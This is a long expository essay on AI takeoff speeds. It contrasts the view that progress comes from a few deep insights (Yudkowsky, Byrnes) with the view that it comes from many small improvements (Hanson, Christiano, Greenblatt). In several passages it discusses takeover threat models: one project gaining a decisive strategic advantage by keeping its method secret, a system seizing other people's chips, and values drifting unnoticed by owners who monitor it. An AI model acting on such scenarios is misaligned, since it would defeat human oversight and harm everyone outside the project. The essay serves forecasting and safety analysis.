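# Few large insights or many small improvements: how AI progress arrives and what that means for takeoff

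## The question and where it came from

AI systems improve because researchers find new methods, engineers reduce wasted time and memory, and companies buy more computers and gather more data. People who forecast AI disagree about whether most of the total gain comes from a few large advances, which would make progress "lumpy", or from many small ones, which would make it "granular". This disagreement took its present form in 2008, as part of a larger argument about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability.

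Suppose that in one field, each of a hundred research teams finds a way to make AI systems one per cent better, and that the gains multiply. Together they make systems 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times better. In a second field, ninety-nine teams find nothing and the other finds a single idea that makes its systems 2.7 times better. If both fields normally improve by 40 per cent a year, each has gained about three years of progress. Once every team has copied every other, the two fields have equally good systems. Before then, no team in the first field leads by more than one per cent, while one team in the second is about three years ahead of the rest. If that team keeps its idea secret and uses its better systems to look for the next one, its lead may grow.

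### How the debate began

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared a blog called Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After a first exchange in June, they argued there through November and December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mostly of these posts and also includes a transcript of their live debate in 2011.

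Hanson opened the autumn round with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff have chosen a set of tools that are good for improving one another. They plan to keep the improvements private, repeat the process many times, and emerge only when their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

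A few days later, Hanson introduced the word "lumpy" in a list of some fifteen factors that decide how far the best of several competing firms pulls ahead of the rest. One factor was "lumpy design". The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, relative to many small ones, the more the competitors' results spread out. Information leaks between rivals narrow the spread. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He also complained about the title of Hanson's post and suggested that the real subject was local versus global takeoff.

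A takeoff is local when one project pulls far ahead of all others. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the typical case, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find and apply a big innovation in AI software. A fast local takeoff came to be called a "foom". Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008 that he expected one to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, though he added ten days later that his argument would still hold if it took two years. He noted that most of his critics objected to the claim that takeoff would be fast. Hanson objected instead to the claim that it would be local, and was quite ready to believe that an economy with machine minds in it would grow very quickly as a whole.

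Recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems improve the AI systems that succeed them, was supposed to drive a foom. The idea is older than the debate, and Yudkowsky begins his technical report on it with a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and sciences for thousands of years with a brain they could not redesign, whereas an AI that could rewrite itself would be changing the system that does the rewriting.

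He expected a threshold, and a simple series shows how one could exist. Suppose a gain of one unit lets the AI find a further gain of r units, which lets it find r² more, and so on. If r is one half, the total gain approaches two units, but if r is one or more, it grows without limit. Real systems may not follow such a simple rule, and Hanson thought this kind of reasoning left out too much, especially diminishing returns.

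Hanson and Yudkowsky both came to the question of insights near the end of their debate. On 7 December Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" and suspected that it depended on how powerful AI's deep design ideas are, and on how many of them someone could find and how quickly. He imagined twenty such ideas, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so gave the project just enough extra strength to find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. On the same day, by his own account, Yudkowsky had worn himself out on a walk by asking "How much of the AI problem compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail.

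In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky met at the trading firm Jane Street Capital to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience went from 45 for and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against, so the debate mainly left more people undecided. Hanson still held his earlier view about a decade after the original posts, when he wrote that the main reason he could see "to expect relatively local AI progress is if AI progress is unusually lumpy".

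### Architecture and content

The design ideas Hanson had in mind concerned what the two men called architecture, as opposed to content. Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. In a mind, architecture is the general method of learning and reasoning, and content is the accumulated knowledge and skill. Adding the fact that Paris is the capital of France leaves the rest of the mind unchanged, while changing how the mind learns affects everything it learns afterwards.

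The distinction matters because content seems to grow in small pieces. Many people can supply these pieces, and can share them where systems follow common standards. An architectural insight, however, could be one large piece. Hanson wrote in 2011 that a local takeoff would need an insight that a mind must be restructured to use, so that ordinary human researchers could not adopt it for their own thinking. He also said that the general advantages of computers over brains, such as editable code, would not put one team ahead, because every competing team has them.

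Their test case was Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI in existence. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he turned to supplying the knowledge. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of Cyc's knowledge as fake because the program handled words like "Paris" without understanding what they referred to. He held that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, and that it is "mostly about architecture". His example of a deep architectural insight was Bayes nets, a mathematical scheme for representing how some facts bear on others and revising beliefs as evidence comes in.

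### The same distinction in today's systems

Today's AI fits neither man's 2008 picture very well. A modern model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it instead of entering knowledge by hand. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A rule of thumb for the usual kind of language model is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) it reads in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads two trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

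A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's error as a function of its training compute, size or data. A common form is E = E₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute, E₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and cutting the remainder by another 11 per cent takes ten times more compute again. Each curve describes one method. A better method shifts or bends the curve, and researchers express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would have needed to do as well.

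Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training is whatever developers do to the model after that, such as showing it examples of good answers, adjusting it towards answers people prefer, or letting it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed.

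In the terms used in 2008, much of what a model learns in these stages is content, and the procedure by which it learns is architecture. Machine-learning researchers now use "architecture" only for the layout of the network, so an old claim about architecture can cover changes that they would classify as training methods or data. Compute is harder to classify because it is neither a design idea nor knowledge, yet more of it lets the same design acquire more knowledge.

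### Why the answer matters

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. If AI progress comes from many small improvements, with a hundred teams each adding one per cent, no team gets such a lead from its own discovery. If progress comes from a few large insights, a team might get one, provided its insight is big enough and stays secret for long enough. The answer therefore bears on how many companies or governments will hold advanced AI at about the same level, but it does not settle how humans will fare. When Hanson described an AI industry that grew fast without a runaway leader, Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not zoom ahead of people.

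The question also affects how much warning the world would get. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson considers AI unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he observed that if a foom took two years and outsiders noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

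*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses what people could do with more warning. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can test how AIs slightly below human level behave, and governments have time to respond. If takeoff is sudden, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can try them on the AIs they are meant for.

The question also matters for safety work, because if one project is going to leave all others behind, the care its members take could decide the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky's default case in 2008 was that researchers with shallow insights would build an AI whose values would drift as it changed itself and then freeze for good. He wanted a project that understood its AI well enough to guarantee that its values would survive a billion successive self-modifications.

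Hanson stated the condition for such a plan in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Every team building AIs would have to commit to giving them good values. Failing that, whichever team succeeded first would have to do so itself and then prevent the others from going ahead. He doubted that this was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require. But if many systems have similar ability, one careful developer cannot protect the world from a careless one, and safety depends on rules that bind all developers.

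### Who takes part

Economists such as Hanson approach the question through research on growth and innovation, and ask how large useful advances have usually been. Yudkowsky objected that this approach fills the future with "little black boxes" that resemble humans, when it should look inside the box. Hanson replied that concepts invented for this question and untested on real problems are a poor guide.

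Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, are on both sides. Paul Christiano, one of the best known, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects the world's economic output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling now takes about twenty-five years. He still gives a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest.

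A third group measures progress. Researchers at AI Impacts have collected historical cases in which a technology did or did not leap ahead of its earlier trend. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how fast training compute grows and how much improvements in algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result.

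## The case for a few deep insights

People who expect a few insights to decide how AI develops often begin by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If a modest change to a brain had such large effects, a modest change to the design of an AI might too. Yudkowsky (2013) developed this argument at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he announced as a more coherent successor to his 2008 debate with Hanson. In the debate he had stressed that people built civilisation with brains they could not redesign, but in the report he went further back, to the millions of years when natural selection was still redesigning those brains.

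### From chimpanzees to humans

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks size explains little of the difference in intelligence. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human line, into a human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years. He concludes that most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it lies in how the brain processes information. Differences among people also support this view. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more scientific work than an average person of his time, apparently with a brain less than twice the average size.

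Yudkowsky reads the growth of the brain as a sign that its algorithms were improving. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and more thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go to other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made each extra bit of brain more valuable. In the same way, a better AI algorithm could make it worth buying more computers to run it on.

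Yudkowsky also sees no signs that each gain was much harder than the last. In his account, which he admits is very simplified, natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It worked through random mutation and recombination, with no foresight. An AI that redesigns itself would get better at redesigning as it went, so he expects it to make the same gains much faster.

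Yudkowsky also argued, in a written conversation with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), that there cannot be very many genes separating humans from chimpanzees, because natural selection adds genes slowly. Yet those genes opened up many fields at once. A brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could later handle the chemistry, metallurgy and physics of a nuclear power plant. Yudkowsky infers that some small changes to a mind's design yield "a lump of capability". An AI project with nineteen of twenty critical insights might therefore be far less than 95 per cent as capable as a project with all twenty.

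All this supports the idea that small differences in design can have very large effects, but it doesn't settle whether those differences amounted to a few insights. A steady climb over five million years, through mutations that each helped a little, looks more like many small improvements that eventually crossed a threshold. Yudkowsky's own example of a threshold is similar. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago would become able to sustain a nuclear reaction between its 56th and 57th layers. The last layer was no better than the others, but it took the pile past the point where the neutron level would rise and then settle. The level instead doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky allows that an AI might take off in the same way if someone ran an existing design on vastly more computing power.

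In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano objected that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Natural selection improves survival and reproduction, and other traits can change abruptly while these improve smoothly. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when people aim at general ability. But he held that human evolution still shows that a small change can produce a widely general design, and that developers could come across such a design before shallower systems had transformed the economy.

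The chimpanzee case is harder to dismiss for anyone who thinks that brains are close to the limits of efficiency and that intelligence grows smoothly with computing power. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* pointed out that the same reasoning would seem to rule out humans pulling so far ahead of other animals.

### Insight or culture

*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* relies on the chimpanzee case, but a commenter on the post attributed most of the human leap to culture, because learning is much faster than evolution. An animal's brain goes through billions of learning steps for each step of evolution, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on what they knew, their learning added up across generations and soon outran genetic change. This account does not require a small improvement in general ability to have had extreme returns.

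Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument in 2013. He accepted that humans owe part of their success to being far more numerous than chimpanzees and much better at communicating. Suppose that going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1 per cent of it multiplies a society's output far more than going from 1 per cent to 99. Then a thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might not outdo a hundred million who share a little. The human leap would then be a one-time gain that AI could not repeat.

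Against this, he asked why the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech if the main gain came from crossing the first threshold. He also answered this objection himself, saying that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

The two explanations overlap, since some change in the brain had to make language and teaching possible. But they have different implications for what an AI developer could repeat. If the leap came from better general reasoning, further changes of the same kind might bring further leaps. If it came from starting to accumulate knowledge, an AI trained on humanity's writing already has much of the benefit, though AIs that copied skills perfectly from one another could still gain more. The evolutionary record can't be used to determine which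 explanation is right, because it offers only one species as evidence.

### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe, bases his case on the brain in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He thinks today's language models lack it and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and research.

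Byrnes's proof that such a core exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and has to learn what it knows. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how it works, which have led at best to toy simulations. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a system that sees, speaks, reasons and founds companies. Byrnes infers that at least one extremely powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

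Someone who doubts the role of the cortex can apply the argument to the whole brain. The instructions for building it fit into the human genome, whose three billion letters would take up less than a gigabyte. A commenter under the post estimated that the part coding for the brain takes up about one megabyte. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. In the terms of the 2008 debate, people learn the content using an architecture that takes little information to specify.

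Byrnes expects AI built on this core to learn new work the way people do. A person gets better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project to adapt their brain. If AI could do the same, neither humans nor other AIs would need to do the research that now goes into fitting AI to each industry.

### How little compute and research

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind would run at human speed on something like one home computer's gaming GPU, and that the same chip could train it from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure comes to roughly 2 × 10²². Another comment under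 the post put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³, about fifteen times as much.

He points out that different learning algorithms already follow different scaling laws, so the curves for today's models are a poor guide to a new method. But in the post he does not defend the one-GPU figure, which rests largely on his opinions about what computations the brain performs.

Byrnes thinks getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will also take little research, 0 to 30 person-years. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that, on his reading, the research takes in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He starts counting when the new method first does something that looks like a step towards general AI. He thinks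 reaching that point is hard, and he expects the method to interest only a few enthusiasts until then.

Byrnes places most of the difficulty before that point because brain-like AI could not get its abilities by imitating people. Language models learn from human text, which quickly brings them near the level of human knowledge but gives them no obvious way past it. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes argues that an algorithm that reached human understanding this way could improve further with little extra research. Developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn.

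He also challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which he expects to become much easier to use once someone understands the brain in outline.

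### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes explains his difference from other forecasters with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but takeoff is still fast because AIs doing the research increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so an ordinary amount of effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. A team of thirty can do 30 person-years of research in a year, but it would need more than 33,000 years to do a million person-years. If takeoff requires that much research, it can be fast only if AI does most of the work.

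Byrnes expects AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most. It might take almost no time if a single training run passed both points. An AI that excelled at AI research could shorten the period further. But by then it would already have the general competence that matters, so Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement.

The takeoff would also be local, because superintelligence might arrive while the developers were still testing the system and few outsiders had heard of it. A project that needs so few chips is under little pressure to earn revenue, and its engineers would have more to gain from improving the model than from releasing it. But the low cost also makes a lead harder to keep, because Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system once the method was public. A single project would therefore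 win only if it kept the method secret, or if its system gained power before others could copy it, for example by taking over other people's chips.

### A short description and a long search

A compact genome limits how long the description of the brain's algorithm can be, but even a short algorithm could take people a long time to find. One megabyte is about eight million bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible one-megabyte files. Animals had nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before natural selection produced a human brain. Unlike natural selection, researchers can work from a finished brain, but they have not yet found its algorithm after decades of study.

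Byrnes answers the objection that such a crowded field would already have found a simple idea by saying that simple ideas can take a long time to find. He compares the situation to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that may turn out to have an elegant proof. He roughly guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

His forecast requires the last stretch to be short, and one commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* thought that evolution is evidence against this. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, each hard to discover, researchers who had found only some of them might have a general AI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker, and they would still have a lot of work ahead.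 But the commenter added that one of the twenty might provide most of the value.

Another reader replied that copying can be more abrupt than inventing. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied similarly that he expects an incomplete brain-like AI to do nothing that language models cannot already do, and so to attract little notice until it is almost finished.

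Another objection was that the cortex may not contain a new algorithm. One commenter cited the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also pointed out that several network designs match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without substantially beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. If this is right, the brain proves that a powerful algorithm is possible, but AI developers largely have that algorithm already.

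### The objection from compute

Ryan Greenblatt, who publishes on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed criticism under Byrnes's post. Byrnes had said that he disagreed with most of his colleagues because they expect language models to scale up to superintelligence and he does not. Greenblatt replied that his forecast, a takeoff lasting from six months to a few years, does not depend much on whether they do. He gave a 65 per cent chance that language models would be the main route to general AI if it arrives before 2035, and he expected even a very different method to arrive gradually.

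Greenblatt considers compute a key driver of progress. The first working version of a new method will probably be inefficient, but an organisation with a huge cluster of chips can still get useful results from it. He therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine the early version with language models or train it on human text, which would bring its progress closer to existing trends.

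When Byrnes asked what would slow things down, Greenblatt answered that an early system might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and that finding the improvements to close that gap would take time. He added that much of a modern language model also has a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, yet getting from that core to current systems took years of research.

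The disagreement extends to how quickly AI would pass through the range of human ability. Greenblatt measured the progress of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, in standard deviations of human skill. A player two standard deviations above average beats about 98 per cent of other players. He estimated that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take about 30 to 300 times more compute.

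Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, examined the returns to further progress once AIs match top humans. In his comment, he estimated a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much effective compute.

He did not rule out Byrnes's scenario. He gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 per cent chance of a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI fully automates AI research.

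In the comments, Byrnes denied that human text would make progress smoother. He imagined giving a clever person, Alice, a reflex that made her repeat whatever she had heard Bob say in a similar situation. The reflex would hinder her understanding, because without it she can notice that Bob's remark makes no sense to her and ask what he means. Byrnes expects an AI that includes this kind of imitation to be no better than a language model, and his forecast covers only what happens after a system surpasses language models. Greenblatt replied that humans do learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some use for human data, even if the brain's own algorithm has no use for it.

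Byrnes also asked what the efficiency gains in language models had consisted of. He gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) and linked it to Greenblatt's comment. He estimated that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm had probably made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He attributed much of the other progress to better data and to tuning for particular hardware, which has a ceiling.

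If so, researchers get close to the best that a given method allows fairly quickly, and a new method would not need thousands of person-years of refinement. Byrnes thinks researchers would refine brain-like AI even faster, because its abilities would not depend on training data and they could test ideas quickly with small training runs. He does not consider the comparison strong evidence and acknowledges that he has no experience training language models. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that his efficiency estimate left out important gains. The commenter would also count training on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers, because it lets a small model match a larger one that has not had such training.

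Even if Byrnes is right about language models, a new method could first work on a large cluster, because its earliest version might be very inefficient. He expects researchers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the method is still obscure. To win, a small team would have to make enough of these gains before a company with far more chips saw that the method worked.

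## The case for many small improvements

Hanson accepts that large insights happen. In the 2008 debate he guessed that insights follow something like a power law, with many small in scope and a few large. He has since named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where one big innovation supplied much of the value. But he thinks such cases are too rare for anyone to expect one in AI without special evidence.

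### From ordinary innovation to AI

Hanson reads the economic research on innovation as showing that small advances usually supply most of the value, and he sees the same pattern in computer science and in AI so far. Someone who expects one AI project to jump far ahead of the rest therefore has to explain why future AI progress will differ from past progress. Hanson writes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that such a sudden local jump, or "foom", seems unlikely "because innovation is rarely that lumpy".

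*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review that scores the two men's predictions, quotes Hanson's 2011 account of AI's record. He thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, and that most recent successes came from combining many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at a television quiz that year. The reviewer thinks later events favoured Hanson on this point, because growing compute drove so much of the progress after 2012. By contrast, Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But progress from more compute is different from progress through many small ideas, so this record supports Hanson's doubts about grand new designs more than his claim about small ones.

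Hanson also argued, in his interview with AI Impacts, that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. Suppose a team thinks of a design that could make its system ten times better, but only after forty fixes that take a month each. Even if the idea came in a day, the improvement would take more than three years, and rivals who heard of the idea could start on the same fixes.

Lumpiness also affects the chance that AI arrives surprisingly soon. In a 2019 interview, Hanson, who thought human-level AI was at least a century away, imagined an average wait of two centuries. If AI depends on a single discovery that is equally likely every year, there is a 1-in-200 chance that it arrives next year. If it takes a hundred successive discoveries, each with an average wait of two years, the expected total is still 200 years, but lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel. The standard deviation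 therefore falls from about 200 years to 20, and arrival next year becomes practically impossible. The same reasoning works for any average wait, but it requires some idea of how many steps remain.

He sees no reason for minds to be an exception. In his view, intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, and the more specific ones provide most of the value. He also reads the research on human origins differently from Yudkowsky, and thinks several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible, without a clear change in its architecture. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

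### Three rare conditions

In 2023 Hanson put the probability of a foom at much less than one per cent. A foom would require a very lumpy advance, a technique that improves abilities broadly, and a project that keeps a powerful technique secret for a long time. He considers each of these rare and the combination rarer still.

A local takeoff needs an advance that is large, broadly useful and slow to spread to rivals, because rivals can otherwise keep up. A small advance gives a project only a small lead. A large advance that helps only with chess gives it a lead only in chess. If the advance is large and broad but rivals soon learn of it, they copy it before the project has turned its lead into lasting power.

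Suppose one advance in ten is very lumpy, one in ten is broad, and one in ten stays secret for a long time. If these traits are independent, one advance in 1,000 has all three. One reader of Hanson's argument suspected that the first two are correlated, since an AI able to improve itself might also progress very fast. If half of all very lumpy advances were broad, the figure would rise to one in 200. A field that produces thousands of advances would see several with all three traits, so the chance that one of them puts a single project ahead of the whole world depends heavily on how extreme an advance that would take.

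Hanson's figure of less than one per cent is for a foom in which the AI also becomes an agent with goals of its own, those goals change radically as it grows, and owners who test and monitor it fail to notice. Someone could accept his figure and still think a local takeoff without these features fairly likely.

### Content and the Cyc project

If a mind's power comes mostly from how much it knows, a single design idea cannot supply much of that power. Hanson illustrated this in the 2011 debate by imagining a group of humans with better-designed brains, left in a forest and cut off from everyone else. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because it could draw on everything it had accumulated.

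This emphasis on content explains his sympathy for Cyc, the hand-built knowledge base that Lenat began in 1984. Cyc's builders would record that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers with a relation meaning "works as". An inference engine could then combine many such facts into long chains of reasoning. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat says that people share millions of pieces of general knowledge. His team treated the program's code as a support for this knowledge and changed it only when new facts would not fit.

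In 2008 Hanson called Cyc's size and scope spectacular and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. He pointed out that if architecture is overrated, a foom driven by architecture is less plausible. But he thought Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. By contrast, as Cyc neared completion, Lenat (1995) had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years.

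Yudkowsky proposed testing such systems by replacing every English name in the program with a random string of characters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but he thought Cyc could do little more than simple mathematics and logic. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that he was clearly right about Cyc, since language models far surpass it and don't need its knowledge. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little information or store it in the wrong form.

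A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went further and argued that Hanson's model predicted deep learning could not work, because intelligence would need custom engineering for each of many skills. Yudkowsky has similarly claimed that Hanson did not expect something like GPT-3 to exist. A language model learns grammar, chemistry and programming through the same training procedure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must build each skill separately.

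But content did matter. The reviewer points out that GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written, and that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for its section on data, more than it lists for architecture. Hanson was right that a capable system needs a great deal of knowledge, but wrong about how it would get it. Because models learn from existing text, content is a weaker argument for gradual progress. Writing facts down by hand takes a large team decades, whereas a company with a better learning algorithm could train a new model on the same text in months. Its rivals could use much the same text, though, so content alone would not give it a lead.

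Hanson predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky whether AI projects would converge. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that the systems could hardly exchange knowledge or improvements. Hanson expected designs to become more standard, as they had in other industries, and sharing to become easier. Most leading systems now use similar networks, and developers can merge two image generators that started from the same model by averaging their parameters.

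Hanson has also disputed the idea that deep learning does away with separate parts. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from different firms. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that deep learning usually favours systems trained as a whole over systems assembled from designed parts. Hanson answered in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that even the best current systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more. He compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected a few giant firms to absorb the whole economy. He wrote that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large, because size brings costs as well as savings.

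### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out how to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build it, someone will produce the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. Extremely powerful AI should therefore arrive after weaker AI has already changed a great deal, though the changes could still come very fast.

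In a 2021 discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano based his case for many small improvements on the beliefs that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and that larger rewards generally attract more people. Either belief alone would make it unlikely that a small team leaps ahead. The team would have to find an idea that needs little further work and that few others had looked for despite the large reward.

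Christiano argued that a small team can be the first to invent something without gaining much power from it. The Wright brothers beat everyone to powered flight with few resources, but he replied that their aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered economically. Few people were working on flight because the first machines were worth so little, and an industry grew as aircraft improved.

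Christiano accepts that a new method can improve much faster than an old one. But it usually starts out worse, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it takes over. Suppose an old method scores 100 and improves by 20 per cent a year, while a new one scores 10 and doubles every year. After four years the old method is still ahead, by 207 to 160, and a year later the new one leads by 320 to 249. Anyone following both methods would have several years to see the change coming. Christiano thinks solar power, digital computers and deep learning all developed roughly like this.

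Christiano's argument could hold even if the ideas are large, provided their first versions are crude and visible. Hanson's argument depends more on the size of the ideas. Christiano is also less certain than Hanson. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent, including 10 to 20 per cent for something like the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky describes.

### Prototypes with almost no effect

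Yudkowsky's main reply was that a nearly complete technology can have almost none of the effect of the complete one. In his published conversation with Christiano, he asked for an example of an earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10 per cent as many transactions. He also asked for an earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He added that the Wright brothers had built prototypes, but not ones that flew at a fifth of the speed of their famous aeroplane.

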